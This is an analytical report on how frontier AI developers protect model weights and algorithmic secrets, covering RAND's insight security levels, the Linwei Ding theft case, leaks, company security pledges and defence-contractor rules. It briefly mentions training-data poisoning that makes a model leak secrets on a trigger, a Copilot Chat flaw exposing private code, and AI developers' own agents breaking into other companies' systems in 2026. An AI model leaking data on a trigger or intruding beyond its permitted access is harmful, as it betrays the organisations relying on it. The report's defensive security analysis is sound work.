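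A skilled engineer could rebuild some algorithmic methods from a five-kilobyte note, which is about 800 words and 200 million times smaller than a one-terabyte model. If an output cap meant that copying the model out of a building took 1,000 days, copying the note would take under half a second. Someone could also read the note over the phone in five or six minutes.

Some insights are much larger. RAND gives the example of a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise. But the code would take up only a megabyte or two, so an attacker could send it out under the same cap in a few minutes.

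A small insight can also be very valuable, and RAND found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Knowing what doesn't work is useful too, because a rival that learns which expensive experiments failed can skip them. One sentence may be enough to reveal those failures.

### How RAND studied the problem

RAND built its framework mainly from expert opinion. Twenty specialists contributed to a workshop in May 2025, ten in person in San Francisco and ten remotely in their own time. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

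Participants judged whether each attack was feasible for each grade of attacker and whether defences could reduce the risk. RAND converted their yes-or-no answers into a five-point scale, then calculated "gap scores" by comparing the attackers' strength with that of the defences. A gap in the attackers' favour suggested that a security level was too weak, and a large gap in the defences' favour suggested that it was stricter than necessary.

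The participants were mostly security specialists. RAND lists only one with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, which is a weak basis for judging how much the stricter levels would slow researchers down. The appendix that RAND cites for the full feasibility scores doesn't contain them, so outsiders can't see how close the judgements were, or count the routes open to each attacker as they can with the 2024 scores for model weights.

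### Forty-four routes, six of them new

The report lists 44 attack vectors. Thirty-eight come from the earlier study of weights, and RAND added six for insights:

- drawing secrets out of an employee in a seemingly innocent conversation, which intelligence officers call elicitation
- learning them from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
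- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights when it meets a trigger

Five of the six depend on what people say, show or remember. They would not work for stealing a terabyte of data, but they can work very well for stealing an idea. RAND cites a 2016 experiment in which testers walked into offices at 46 companies and tried to capture sensitive information by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half the time within 15 minutes. 3M, which sponsored the experiment, sells privacy filters for screens, so the exact figure deserves some suspicion.

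Human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people, worried the participants most. AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences and parties, and may not know which details their employer considers secret. Three of the 20 participants specialised in human intelligence attacks, which could have biased the discussion, but the conclusion makes sense because people can remember algorithmic secrets.

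An AI coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may also show employees code from projects they have no permission to open. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, that let attackers extract source code and passwords from private projects. A developer that divides its research among separate teams has to limit each team's assistant to that team's work, which makes the assistants less useful.

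### Five levels of protection for insights

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five grades of attacker as its security levels for weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) had already treated protecting weights and protecting algorithmic secrets separately. A company might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

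The central principle is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person or system only the information they need. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Meant to stop | Some of the measures it adds | How it divides research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Intrusion detection on important computers, test models kept off the open internet | No formal division |
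| ISL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Encrypted disks, approved browser extensions, exit procedures for leavers | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | No personal devices or USB drives, screening of new hires, alerts for unusual behaviour | Codenamed compartments with access lists and monitored transfers |
| ISL4 | Standard state operations (OC4) | No Wi-Fi, soundproofed rooms, approval for foreign travel | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
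| ISL5 | Most top-priority state operations (OC5) | No remote work, government-style vetting, possibly housing on site | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers for the top compartments |

RAND illustrates the levels with a hypothetical request. Dr Chen chooses training data at a frontier company and needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different mixtures of data. If the company takes no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, she reads it in the other team's files, which any employee can open. At ISL2, that team's leader sends her a summary instead.

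At ISL3, someone with access to the recipe's compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At ISL4, two people must approve the request, the requester's copy carries a unique marker, and her computer tracks any document she makes from it.

At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her question goes through an administrator, two researchers write the answer, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then hand it over on a removable drive at an agreed place.

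An intruder who took over Dr Chen's account would get the full recipe at ISL1 but only a summary at ISL2. Much of the protection against such an intruder therefore comes from a change that costs very little. RAND thinks many frontier developers have probably already taken the measures in the first two levels. ISL3 is a bigger step, but an ordinary company could still take it.

Some ISL4 measures are weaker against a state than they appear. RAND suggests "canary traps", in which the company gives people slightly different versions of a secret so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person who leaked it. But a foreign intelligence service would keep its copy hidden, and the trap may fail if the leaker paraphrases the secret. RAND's levels rely on controlling people because no technology can stop them from remembering secrets. At ISL4, staff must report relationships that could expose them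 to pressure, and at ISL5 the company may forbid some trips.

The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. At the higher levels, most experts from intelligence considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. The two sides broadly agreed on how expensive and disruptive the strictest measures would be, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified them.

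### Splitting a recipe that 200 people know

RAND doesn't estimate how long Dr Chen would wait for her answer at each level, although the burden of compartmentalisation depends heavily on that wait. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose 200 people know a complete training recipe, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking what they know in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks the recipe that year is 63%. Now suppose the company divides the recipe into five parts. Ten people still know all of it, and the other 190 form five teams of 38, each of which knows one part.

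The chance that somebody leaks something is still 63%, because 200 people still hold secrets. But the chance that one person leaks the whole recipe falls to about 5%. A thief could also collect the parts separately, but the chance that all five teams leak in the same year is only about 0.02%.

These figures fit accidental leaks better than espionage. A foreign intelligence service that learned who the ten were would concentrate on them. If this raised each person's chance of leaking to 5%, the company would have a 40% chance of losing the whole recipe. The ten therefore need much stronger protection than everyone else, and the company should avoid publicizing who they are.

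The split also slows research. Suppose a typical project takes 50 working days and raises ten questions that only another team can answer. If researchers can do nothing useful while they wait, the delays add up as follows.

| Wait for each answer | Length of project | Research lost over a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 days | None |
| Half a day | 55 days | 1.1 months |
| One day | 60 days | 2.0 months |
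| Two days | 70 days | 3.4 months |

If the recipe gives the developer a four-month lead, cutting the chance of losing it from 63% to 5% saves about 2.3 months of lead on average. The split is worthwhile only if answers arrive within about a day. A developer could improve the result by paying people to answer questions quickly, or by drawing the boundaries where few questions cross them. This calculation, like the earlier one for weights, leaves out any harm to the public.

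Besides having to wait, Dr Chen gets a summary that covers only the question she thought to ask, when she might have noticed something more important in the full recipe.

The Manhattan Project offers some evidence that withholding information from staff can make their work slower and more dangerous. At Los Alamos, the young technicians who ran the calculating machines at first had no idea what their numbers were for. The physicist Richard Feynman got permission to tell them, and recalled that they went from solving three problems in nine months to solving nine in three months. He was a keen storyteller, so the figures may be unreliable, but the technicians had started inventing better methods once they understood the purpose. At the Oak Ridge uranium plant, staff who had been told little about the bomb's physics were storing enriched uranium in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction.

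Compartmentalization didn't stop the Manhattan Project's most damaging spies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the early atomic spies, finds that they passed on the plutonium bomb's design and methods of enriching uranium. It argues that counterintelligence suffered partly because the project couldn't be selective about whom it hired, and a frontier developer that needs one of a few dozen specialists faces the same problem.

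### What the law can do about people who leave

Staff also take what they know with them when they change jobs. If 200 people know a recipe and 10% of staff leave each year, about 20 of those people will leave in the first year. RAND's experts thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees, who may not realise that what they remember is secret.

RAND's measures for ISL1 include non-disclosure agreements, which trade secret law supports. US federal law protects information if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. An employee who downloads a training recipe before leaving can face a lawsuit or prison, and the maximum sentence is longer if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. A company that labels its secrets and limits access to them can also more easily prove in court that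 it took reasonable measures.

Trade secret law is much less useful for protecting what employees remember when they leave. It allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, and courts generally let people use the skill and experience they gained in earlier jobs. An engineer who has spent three years learning which training runs tend to fail will know many things that are hard to classify as either general experience or trade secrets. Patents don't solve the problem, because a company has to publish an invention to patent it.

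California, where several leading American developers have their headquarters, gives employers even less control. State law voids nearly all non-compete clauses, and since 2024 it has explicitly covered contracts signed elsewhere. California courts have also rejected the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", under which an employer can block a move by arguing that the person couldn't do the new job without using the former employer's secrets. A researcher can therefore leave one frontier developer and join a rival within days. British contracts can be stricter, and Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some staff in Britain to stay out of the industry for up to a year.

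An employee who moves between two American companies doesn't directly give secrets to a foreign state. But once several companies use the same method, a spy can steal it from whichever has the worst security. Trade secret law won't deter a foreign intelligence service, though the prospect of prison may deter an employee it tries to recruit.

### What the public standards ask for

EN 304 223 has no provision specifically on research secrets, but it requires developers to document their data, models and prompts. This is good practice, though it gives developers more documents to protect.

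ISO/IEC 27001 is more useful here. Its annex lists controls for classifying and labelling information, screening staff, keeping desks clear and preventing leaks, all of which RAND introduces at ISL3. But a company can leave out controls if it can justify not needing them, and its certificate may not cover the research department.

RAND cites general NIST documents for many of its security measures, so a standards body could write requirements for protecting research secrets largely from existing material. Lawmakers have concentrated on model weights, and neither California's SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act has an equivalent requirement for training methods.

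### How long a secret stays valuable

The case for protecting algorithmic insights is that both the developer and a thief can use a good one in every model they build afterwards. The *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of Situational Awareness expects foreign spies to target "key algorithmic secrets", meaning the breakthroughs needed to build AI with human-level abilities. It criticises the leading labs for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than with that of national defence projects.

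Other companies may discover a secret method independently. *Background for Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* calls this multiple discovery. It is especially likely when a product shows that an idea works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. The secret lasted about four months, until DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, in January 2025 and published its training method. US agencies allege that DeepSeek also copied from American models, so the discovery may not have been entirely independent.

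Researchers also publish a great deal. RAND's appendix of important insights consists of published work, including the transformer and the main methods for learning from human feedback. This is partly because RAND could not publish a list of current secrets, but the appendix still shows that inventors chose to share some of the field's most valuable methods.

One rough way to value an algorithmic secret is by the months of ordinary progress it replaces. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given performance halved every eight months. At that rate, a method that saves 30% of the computing power is worth about four months of progress, and one that saves 90% is worth more than two years. If progress is now as fast as the lower end of MIRI's estimate, the 30% saving is worth only about six weeks.

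On these figures, few individual tricks justify ISL4, let alone ISL5, but a frontier developer has many of them. Suppose it has ten secret methods that each reduce the computing power needed by 10%, and that the savings multiply. At the older rate of progress, each method is equivalent to a little over a month of progress, and all ten to about a year. An employee who leaves and remembers two of them shortens the developer's lead by about ten weeks, while an intruder who copies the whole internal library could shorten it by the full year.

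## How well frontier developers are protected now, and what has been stolen

A single employee carried out the best-documented theft from a frontier developer. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. In May 2022 he began using a laptop to copy confidential documents to a personal account. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

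According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took details of Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The case did not involve model weights. It was closer to a theft of algorithmic insights, because a rival could use what Ding took to train its own models more efficiently.

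The size of the theft depends on whether one counts files, documents or pages. The first indictment, announced in the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, referred to more than 500 files. By the trial, prosecutors alleged the theft of over 1,200 documents totaling more than 14,000 pages, and that 105 of them contained trade secrets.

### How Google missed it

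Without hacking anything, Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. A Google security official testified that this removed the information the company's software used to spot confidential files, such as the author and the original folder, according to The Wire China's detailed account of the trial. The software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. At that rate, 1,200 uploads spread over a year would be fewer than one in a million of the events recorded.

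Google also missed simpler signs. In late 2023, while Ding was in China raising money for his own start-up, an intern swiped Ding's badge at an office in California. Ding's laptop had an internet address in China, but the company didn't flag the mismatch.

In early December that year, the security team noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, but suspected him of planning to change jobs and poach colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video call on 8 December, when it was one in the morning in China. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Ding resigned on 26 December. According to the Justice Department, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, so he must have done it after signing the statement.

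Google discovered the theft 19 months after the first upload, and only because someone outside the company told it about a pitch Ding had given to investors in Beijing. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked on a one-way flight to Beijing.

Google had plenty of the logs that EN 304 223 requires, and they helped investigators reconstruct the theft afterwards, but logs do little to prevent a theft if nobody is looking for the right pattern. Comparing badge records with laptop locations would have taken little effort, but it would have exposed only the trip in late 2023, not the copying before it.

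### Whether China's government was behind it

In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the prosecution had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge found the evidence insufficient.

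The ruling depended partly on timing. The judge's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned what Ding knew or intended from May 2022 to April 2023, when he was copying the files. But he held meetings with a state-owned company in Shanghai and applied to a government talent programme there in late 2023, so he seems to have taken the documents first and looked for official support later.

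Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day short of 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*), which the judge thought too low for a theft this serious. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

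The State Department went further in October and sanctioned Ding's company, along with the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It accused MiraclePlus of giving Ding's company seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The Wire China reports that Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 giving MiraclePlus 7% of his company, but the agreement doesn't prove that MiraclePlus paid any money. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

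On the public evidence, Ding was an insider acting for his own benefit, which puts the case at OC3 on RAND's scale. He may not have used what he took. His lawyers pointed out that prosecutors had no evidence that he forwarded the documents to anyone, and an expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. The case shows that an ordinary employee could take know-how from a company as rich as Google for a year without anyone stopping him, but it doesn't show that he could have taken a model.

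A more careful person could have taken less, relied on memory, and been almost impossible to prosecute, because there would have been no uploads for an investigator to find. In August 2022 the chairman of a Chinese start-up that had offered Ding a job asked him to tell its engineers about Google's intranet. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. This overstated how free departing staff legally are to share what they know.

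### Other confirmed thefts and leaks

In early 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board that April but didn't inform the public or the FBI, because no customer data was involved and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. *The New York Times* made the intrusion public in July 2024.

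The company's belief about the hacker may have been right, but the company had a stake in the conclusion, and the FBI had no chance to check it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI and later the author of Situational Awareness, afterwards wrote to the board that the company wasn't doing enough to keep the Chinese government from stealing its secrets.

Model weights have leaked too, though the known cases don't involve foreign intelligence. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither was the most capable model of its day. Both developers had given copies to outsiders, so strong protection of their own data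 centres would not have prevented the leaks.

A case from April 2026 shows how a weakness at a supplier can expose another company. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* relays a Bloomberg report that a worker at an Anthropic contractor got into Claude Mythos and then let colleagues use it. Anthropic had restricted the model because it was good at finding software flaws.

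Hackers had compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool. A second group used the compromise to break into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, and took about four terabytes of data. The breach revealed how Anthropic named its models. This helped the contractor's group guess where Mythos was, which the group reportedly used only for simple jobs, such as making websites, to avoid attracting attention.

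These people gained access to Mythos, but there is no report that they copied its weights. They were curious amateurs, and only one of them had a job that helped them get in. An intelligence service that found the same route could have used the model to look for flaws in other people's software. The supplier provisions in EN 304 223 are meant to catch this kind of weakness, but a developer would have to apply them to firms several steps away in its supply chain.

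### Why silence proves little

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a frontier model, but such a theft could have happened without becoming public. A good intelligence service would try to leave no trace. The developer might not recognise any trace it found, or might recognise it and keep quiet, as OpenAI did about a lesser breach in 2023. An agency that discovered the theft by spying on the thief would also have reasons to keep it secret.

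A lack of public reports should only slightly lower anyone's estimate of the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone puts that chance at 40%, a developer would notice such a theft half the time, and a noticed theft would become public half the time. The public would then not know about three out of four thefts, so hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 33%.

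Developers don't claim to know what has been stolen either. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code. He was sure people were trying to steal such secrets and thought they might be succeeding.

The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that Chinese companies do not have the weights, since a company that had them would have had much less reason to copy a model through its outputs. But an intelligence service could have the weights and not share them with commercial developers, because doing so would increase the risk of discovery.

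In 2026, AI developers' own agents broke into other companies' systems, which showed failures of isolation. The Next Web reported that, as of August, the public knew about these incidents only because the companies had disclosed them.

### Letters from Congress and claims about spies

On 30 September Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their model weights, and for details of their defences. Few cases of stolen weights are known, according to Alper's Reuters report, published in French translation as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. None of the companies immediately replied to her request for comment.

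Khanna exaggerated how easy it is to move a very large file unnoticed when he warned that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click, but he was right to ask about attempted thefts. Details of failed attempts would show who is trying and how, and companies would find them less embarrassing to describe than successful ones. Companies don't have to answer the letters, but if the new Democratic House renews the committee, its chair could ask again with subpoena power.

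In April, senators had sent similar questions to nine companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and two younger developers, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They asked the companies to explain by 20 May how they vet staff and watch for insider threats, how many Chinese nationals they employ, and how many of those have privileged access to weights (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). The senators also asked whether the companies could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies for telling the government about threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

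The question about access would be more useful if it covered people of every nationality. A foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail Americans too, and the number of people who can reach the weights matters more than their citizenship. If a company couldn't give that number, that would be strong evidence of poor security.

Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said on a podcast that he was 90% confident Chinese spies already work at both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He said AI companies vet their staff far less than defence contractors do, and he wants compulsory background checks.

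Coxon's job let him see how the companies hire, so his account of weak vetting deserves some credence. His figure for spies is an opinion, and the report of the interview gives no evidence for it. Modest assumptions can produce a similar figure. If, to use invented numbers, each company had 5,000 employees and each employee had a one in 1,600 chance of working for Chinese intelligence, the chance that both companies employed at least one spy each would be about 91%. Most employees would have no access to weights, so even if Coxon is right, the spies may have little to steal.

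Spies can also approach the companies that developers depend on. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset.

### What the developers promise

The companies' safety policies are better evidence of how they see their defences, because a company has little reason to understate its security. The table lists the commitments that five developers had published by the end of 2025.

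| Developer | Policy | Attackers it aims to stop | Operations by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and some insiders | Covered if broad and untargeted, excluded if aimed at Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No grade of attacker specified | No explicit commitment |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Those of RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do | Covered at SL4, for models that could automate AI research |
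| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | No grade of attacker specified | No explicit commitment |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | "a motivated non-state actor" | Excluded by implication |

None of the five claimed that its existing defences would stop an OC4 team targeting it. Google DeepMind came closest by recommending SL4 for a kind of model it expected to build later. It addressed its recommendations to the whole industry and argued that they would do much less good if only one company followed them.

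In May 2025, Anthropic began applying its stricter security standard, ASL-3, to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve sensitive access and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. That limit implements the output cap that RAND recommends for its highest security levels.

However, Anthropic had narrowed the standard eight days before applying it. The revised text excluded "sophisticated insiders", roughly those with standing access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic was therefore promising somewhat less protection than RAND's SL3 against the people best placed to steal a model. The standard probably would not have covered an employee who behaved as Ding did but whose job gave him regular access to weights.

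Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had given the company a reason to finish its defences on time. Without it, a security team that falls behind schedule has less power to delay a model.

xAI's promise moved the other way. In a draft from February 2025 the company intended to adopt security good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker, and by August it claimed to have done so. It published very little to support the claim. A reader of xAI's policy can't tell how many of RAND's SL3 controls the company had in place.

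Meta qualified its promise more than the other developers did. For its most dangerous category of model, it promised to prevent theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so it would not have to adopt a protection that cost it too much in sales. This qualification has mattered much more since April 2026, when Meta began keeping the weights of its leading model private instead of giving them away.

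OpenAI's framework left the company to decide which attackers to defend against through its own threat modelling, much as EN 304 223 does, but OpenAI has tightened its security in practice. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had put fingerprint readers on some rooms, kept important technology on computers without a network connection, and blocked unapproved internet connections. It had also restricted discussion of some projects to staff who had joined them. Several of these measures resemble those in RAND's higher levels for protecting insights. The newspaper linked the changes to worries about foreign spying and DeepSeek.

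Outsiders have checked little of this. OpenAI's framework provides for independent security audits, and Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for a yearly outside review of whether the company had followed its procedures. But none of the five policies comes with an outside assessor's finding that the defences would stop the attackers in question, and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate wouldn't show that either.

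### Which security level they have reached

Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave one of the few public estimates of frontier developers' security on RAND's scale in *Security*, a May 2025 talk. Thiergart thought most developers were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3. The most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some remained much lower.

She said that this was her own estimate and that the companies don't publish the information. Her work brings her into contact with their security teams, so she is better informed than most outsiders. But a low estimate also helps the case for her task force. The estimate is a year and a half old, and she didn't name any company or give its score.

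Thiergart said in the talk that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. This suggests that the lower end of her range was realistic. A developer with a copy on even one laptop would fall short of SL2 on that point.

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story and published the month before Thiergart's talk, put its fictional leading developer at SL2 in early 2026 and working towards SL3. The two estimates agree but aren't independent, because their authors belong to the same small community and Thiergart cited the forecast in her talk.

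If they were right, the typical developer in 2025 was about two security levels below what RAND recommends for defending against an ordinary state operation. Companies have probably improved their security since. On RAND's timetable, a developer that began introducing the SL3 controls in mid-2025 could have finished by now. SL4 takes much longer, and no developer has publicly shown that it has reached that level.

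## Whether defence contractor rules would work for AI developers

American defence contractors face many of the same foreign intelligence services as frontier AI developers, and the Pentagon has for years made security rules a condition of its contracts. Congress has now told the Pentagon to extend those rules to the AI it buys. The contractors' experience with the rules is some of the best available evidence on how well compulsory security works.

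### Sensitive but unclassified information

The basic rule is a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, from the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing regulations. It applies to contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information, such as engineering drawings. They must provide "adequate security", require the same of subcontractors that receive the information, and report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

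The clause defines adequate security as protection commensurate with the probability and consequences of a loss. This is close to the "proportionate protections" in EN 304 223, but the clause also sets a minimum by requiring contractors to implement NIST's Special Publication 800-171. The Pentagon still uses the second revision, which has 110 requirements, although NIST has published a third.

Several of the 110 requirements fill gaps in the European standard. Contractors must use multifactor authentication, screen people before giving them access, escort visitors and control removable drives. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, so the lowest possible score is −203. Compliance with these requirements is much easier to verify than proportionality, although a company can meet the screening requirement with a fairly shallow check.

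NIST drew most of the list from its controls for moderate-impact systems and did not design it to stop a state. It wrote a supplement, SP 800-172, for information that a state might make a special effort to get. The supplement deals with the "advanced persistent threat", a skilled and well-funded attacker who stays in a network for a long time. It assumes that such an attacker may get in, so many of its requirements are about finding intruders and limiting the damage.

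### Three levels of certification

For years defence contractors simply declared that they complied with cybersecurity rules. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon announced in 2020, was meant to make them prove it.

| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Assessor | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 basic measures | The company | In force |
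| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | All 110 from SP 800-171 | The company or an accredited outsider, depending on the contract | Self-assessment in force, outside assessment suspended |
| 3 | The same kind of information in the most sensitive programmes | The 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | The Pentagon's own assessment centre | Suspended |

At Level 3, a company runs a security operations centre around the clock, searches for intruders its alarms missed, and has testers attack its systems at least once a year. The Pentagon expected only about 1% of contractors to need this level when it wrote the programme's rules.

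CMMC Level 3 leaves out some of SP 800-172, including a requirement that two people authorise critical operations. RAND introduces that measure at SL3, and the SL5 Task Force relies on it heavily. CMMC also has nothing like RAND's hardware limit on outgoing data. There is no official comparison between CMMC and RAND's scale, but judging by their contents, Level 2 is close to SL2 and Level 3 covers a good part of SL3. A frontier developer with a Level 3 certificate would still fall short of what RAND recommends against an ordinary state operation.

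### The suspension

Self-assessment became a condition of new contracts in November 2025. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have made outside assessment a common condition too, but the Pentagon suspended Phase II on 13 July. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) said that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The DFARS clause and SP 800-171 still apply, and the Pentagon said it would check compliance through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments".

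Under a companion memo, contracting officers were to remove the outside and government assessment requirements for Levels 2 and 3 from solicitations and existing contracts, according to Byte Back (2026). Contractors won't need either assessment unless the Pentagon restores the requirement or creates a new one (Morrison Foerster, *Department of War Suspends CMMC*, 2026).

Certification can be expensive for small companies, though estimates vary. The Small Business Administration put outside certification at up to about $593,800 per small firm, a figure that Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites as a main reason for the suspension. At a House hearing on 18 November, the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for Level 2, pay an assessor and fix any problems (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). That is nearly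 $40,000 per employee. Some of the money would pay for protections that the DFARS clause already required, rather than for the assessment itself.

There were also too few assessors. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, acknowledged in the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) that they couldn't complete the necessary evaluations by November. The Government Accountability Office had warned in March, in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), that factors outside the Pentagon's control could impede the programme.

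Neither the cost nor the supply of assessors would be much of a problem for frontier developers. For a company that has spent $1 billion on AI research, $593,800 is about 0.06% of its research spending. A few teams of assessors would be enough for a handful of developers, whereas CMMC needed enough assessors for tens of thousands of contractors. These problems would return if the rules covered every small supplier to a frontier developer, as the DFARS clause covers defence subcontractors who handle the protected information.

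A task force had 60 days to review the CMMC programme. Davies promised to publish its report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). The Pentagon also asked companies how it could make better use of "self-attestation capabilities", according to a notice from the SBA Office of Advocacy. This request suggests that outside assessment may not return in its old form.

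A witness at the November hearing said the task force had concluded that clearer marking of sensitive information would do most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Officials often mark too much, and contractors then protect whole packages of data because of one sensitive item. Frontier developers would have less trouble with weights, which are easy to identify. Their research secrets are more like the engineering drawings that another witness, Allison Giddens, described. A subcontractor needs the manufacturing details in a drawing to do its job, so the company sharing the drawing can't remove them.

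Some companies are continuing with CMMC certification despite the pause in Phase 2. Most respondents to an October survey by Redspin either had Level 2 certification or were working towards it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents may be more interested in certification than the average contractor. Still, a contractor can use a certificate to win business even when no rule requires one. Brillient (2026), a technology contractor, announced its certification on 23 November and advertised it to potential partners.

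### The rules for classified work

A company that handles classified information must follow much stricter rules, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency enforces for most contractors. The company needs a facility clearance, which it can get only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it and shows that it needs access. Its senior managers need personal clearances too, with limited exceptions.

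The government then looks at who owns or influences the company. If a foreign investor could affect how the company protects secrets, the government may require anything from a board resolution to a proxy board of cleared American citizens that runs the business without the owner. Funds from Gulf states have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Small stakes like these would usually need only light measures, but an outside review would cover much of the investor vetting that RAND recommends for developers at SL4.

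Defence contractor employees who need access to classified information go through a government background investigation and then continuous checks. They report foreign contacts and travel, and their employer must run an insider threat programme. The most sensitive intelligence stays in accredited secure rooms, and the SL5 draft borrows the construction rules for those rooms. A frontier developer could copy the rooms and the background questionnaire, but not the government's own checks.

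### Self-assessment and the thefts that continued

Contractors had until the end of 2017 to implement SP 800-171. *The Washington Post* reported in June 2018 that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes of data that January and February from a contractor working on submarine warfare. The stolen data was more than half the size of a one-terabyte model and included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile. It was on the contractor's unclassified network.

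In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were still failing to take basic precautions such as using multifactor authentication, enforcing strong passwords and fixing known weaknesses. In 2022 US agencies reported that several groups of advanced hackers had probably broken into a defence company's network, and that some of them had access for about a year.

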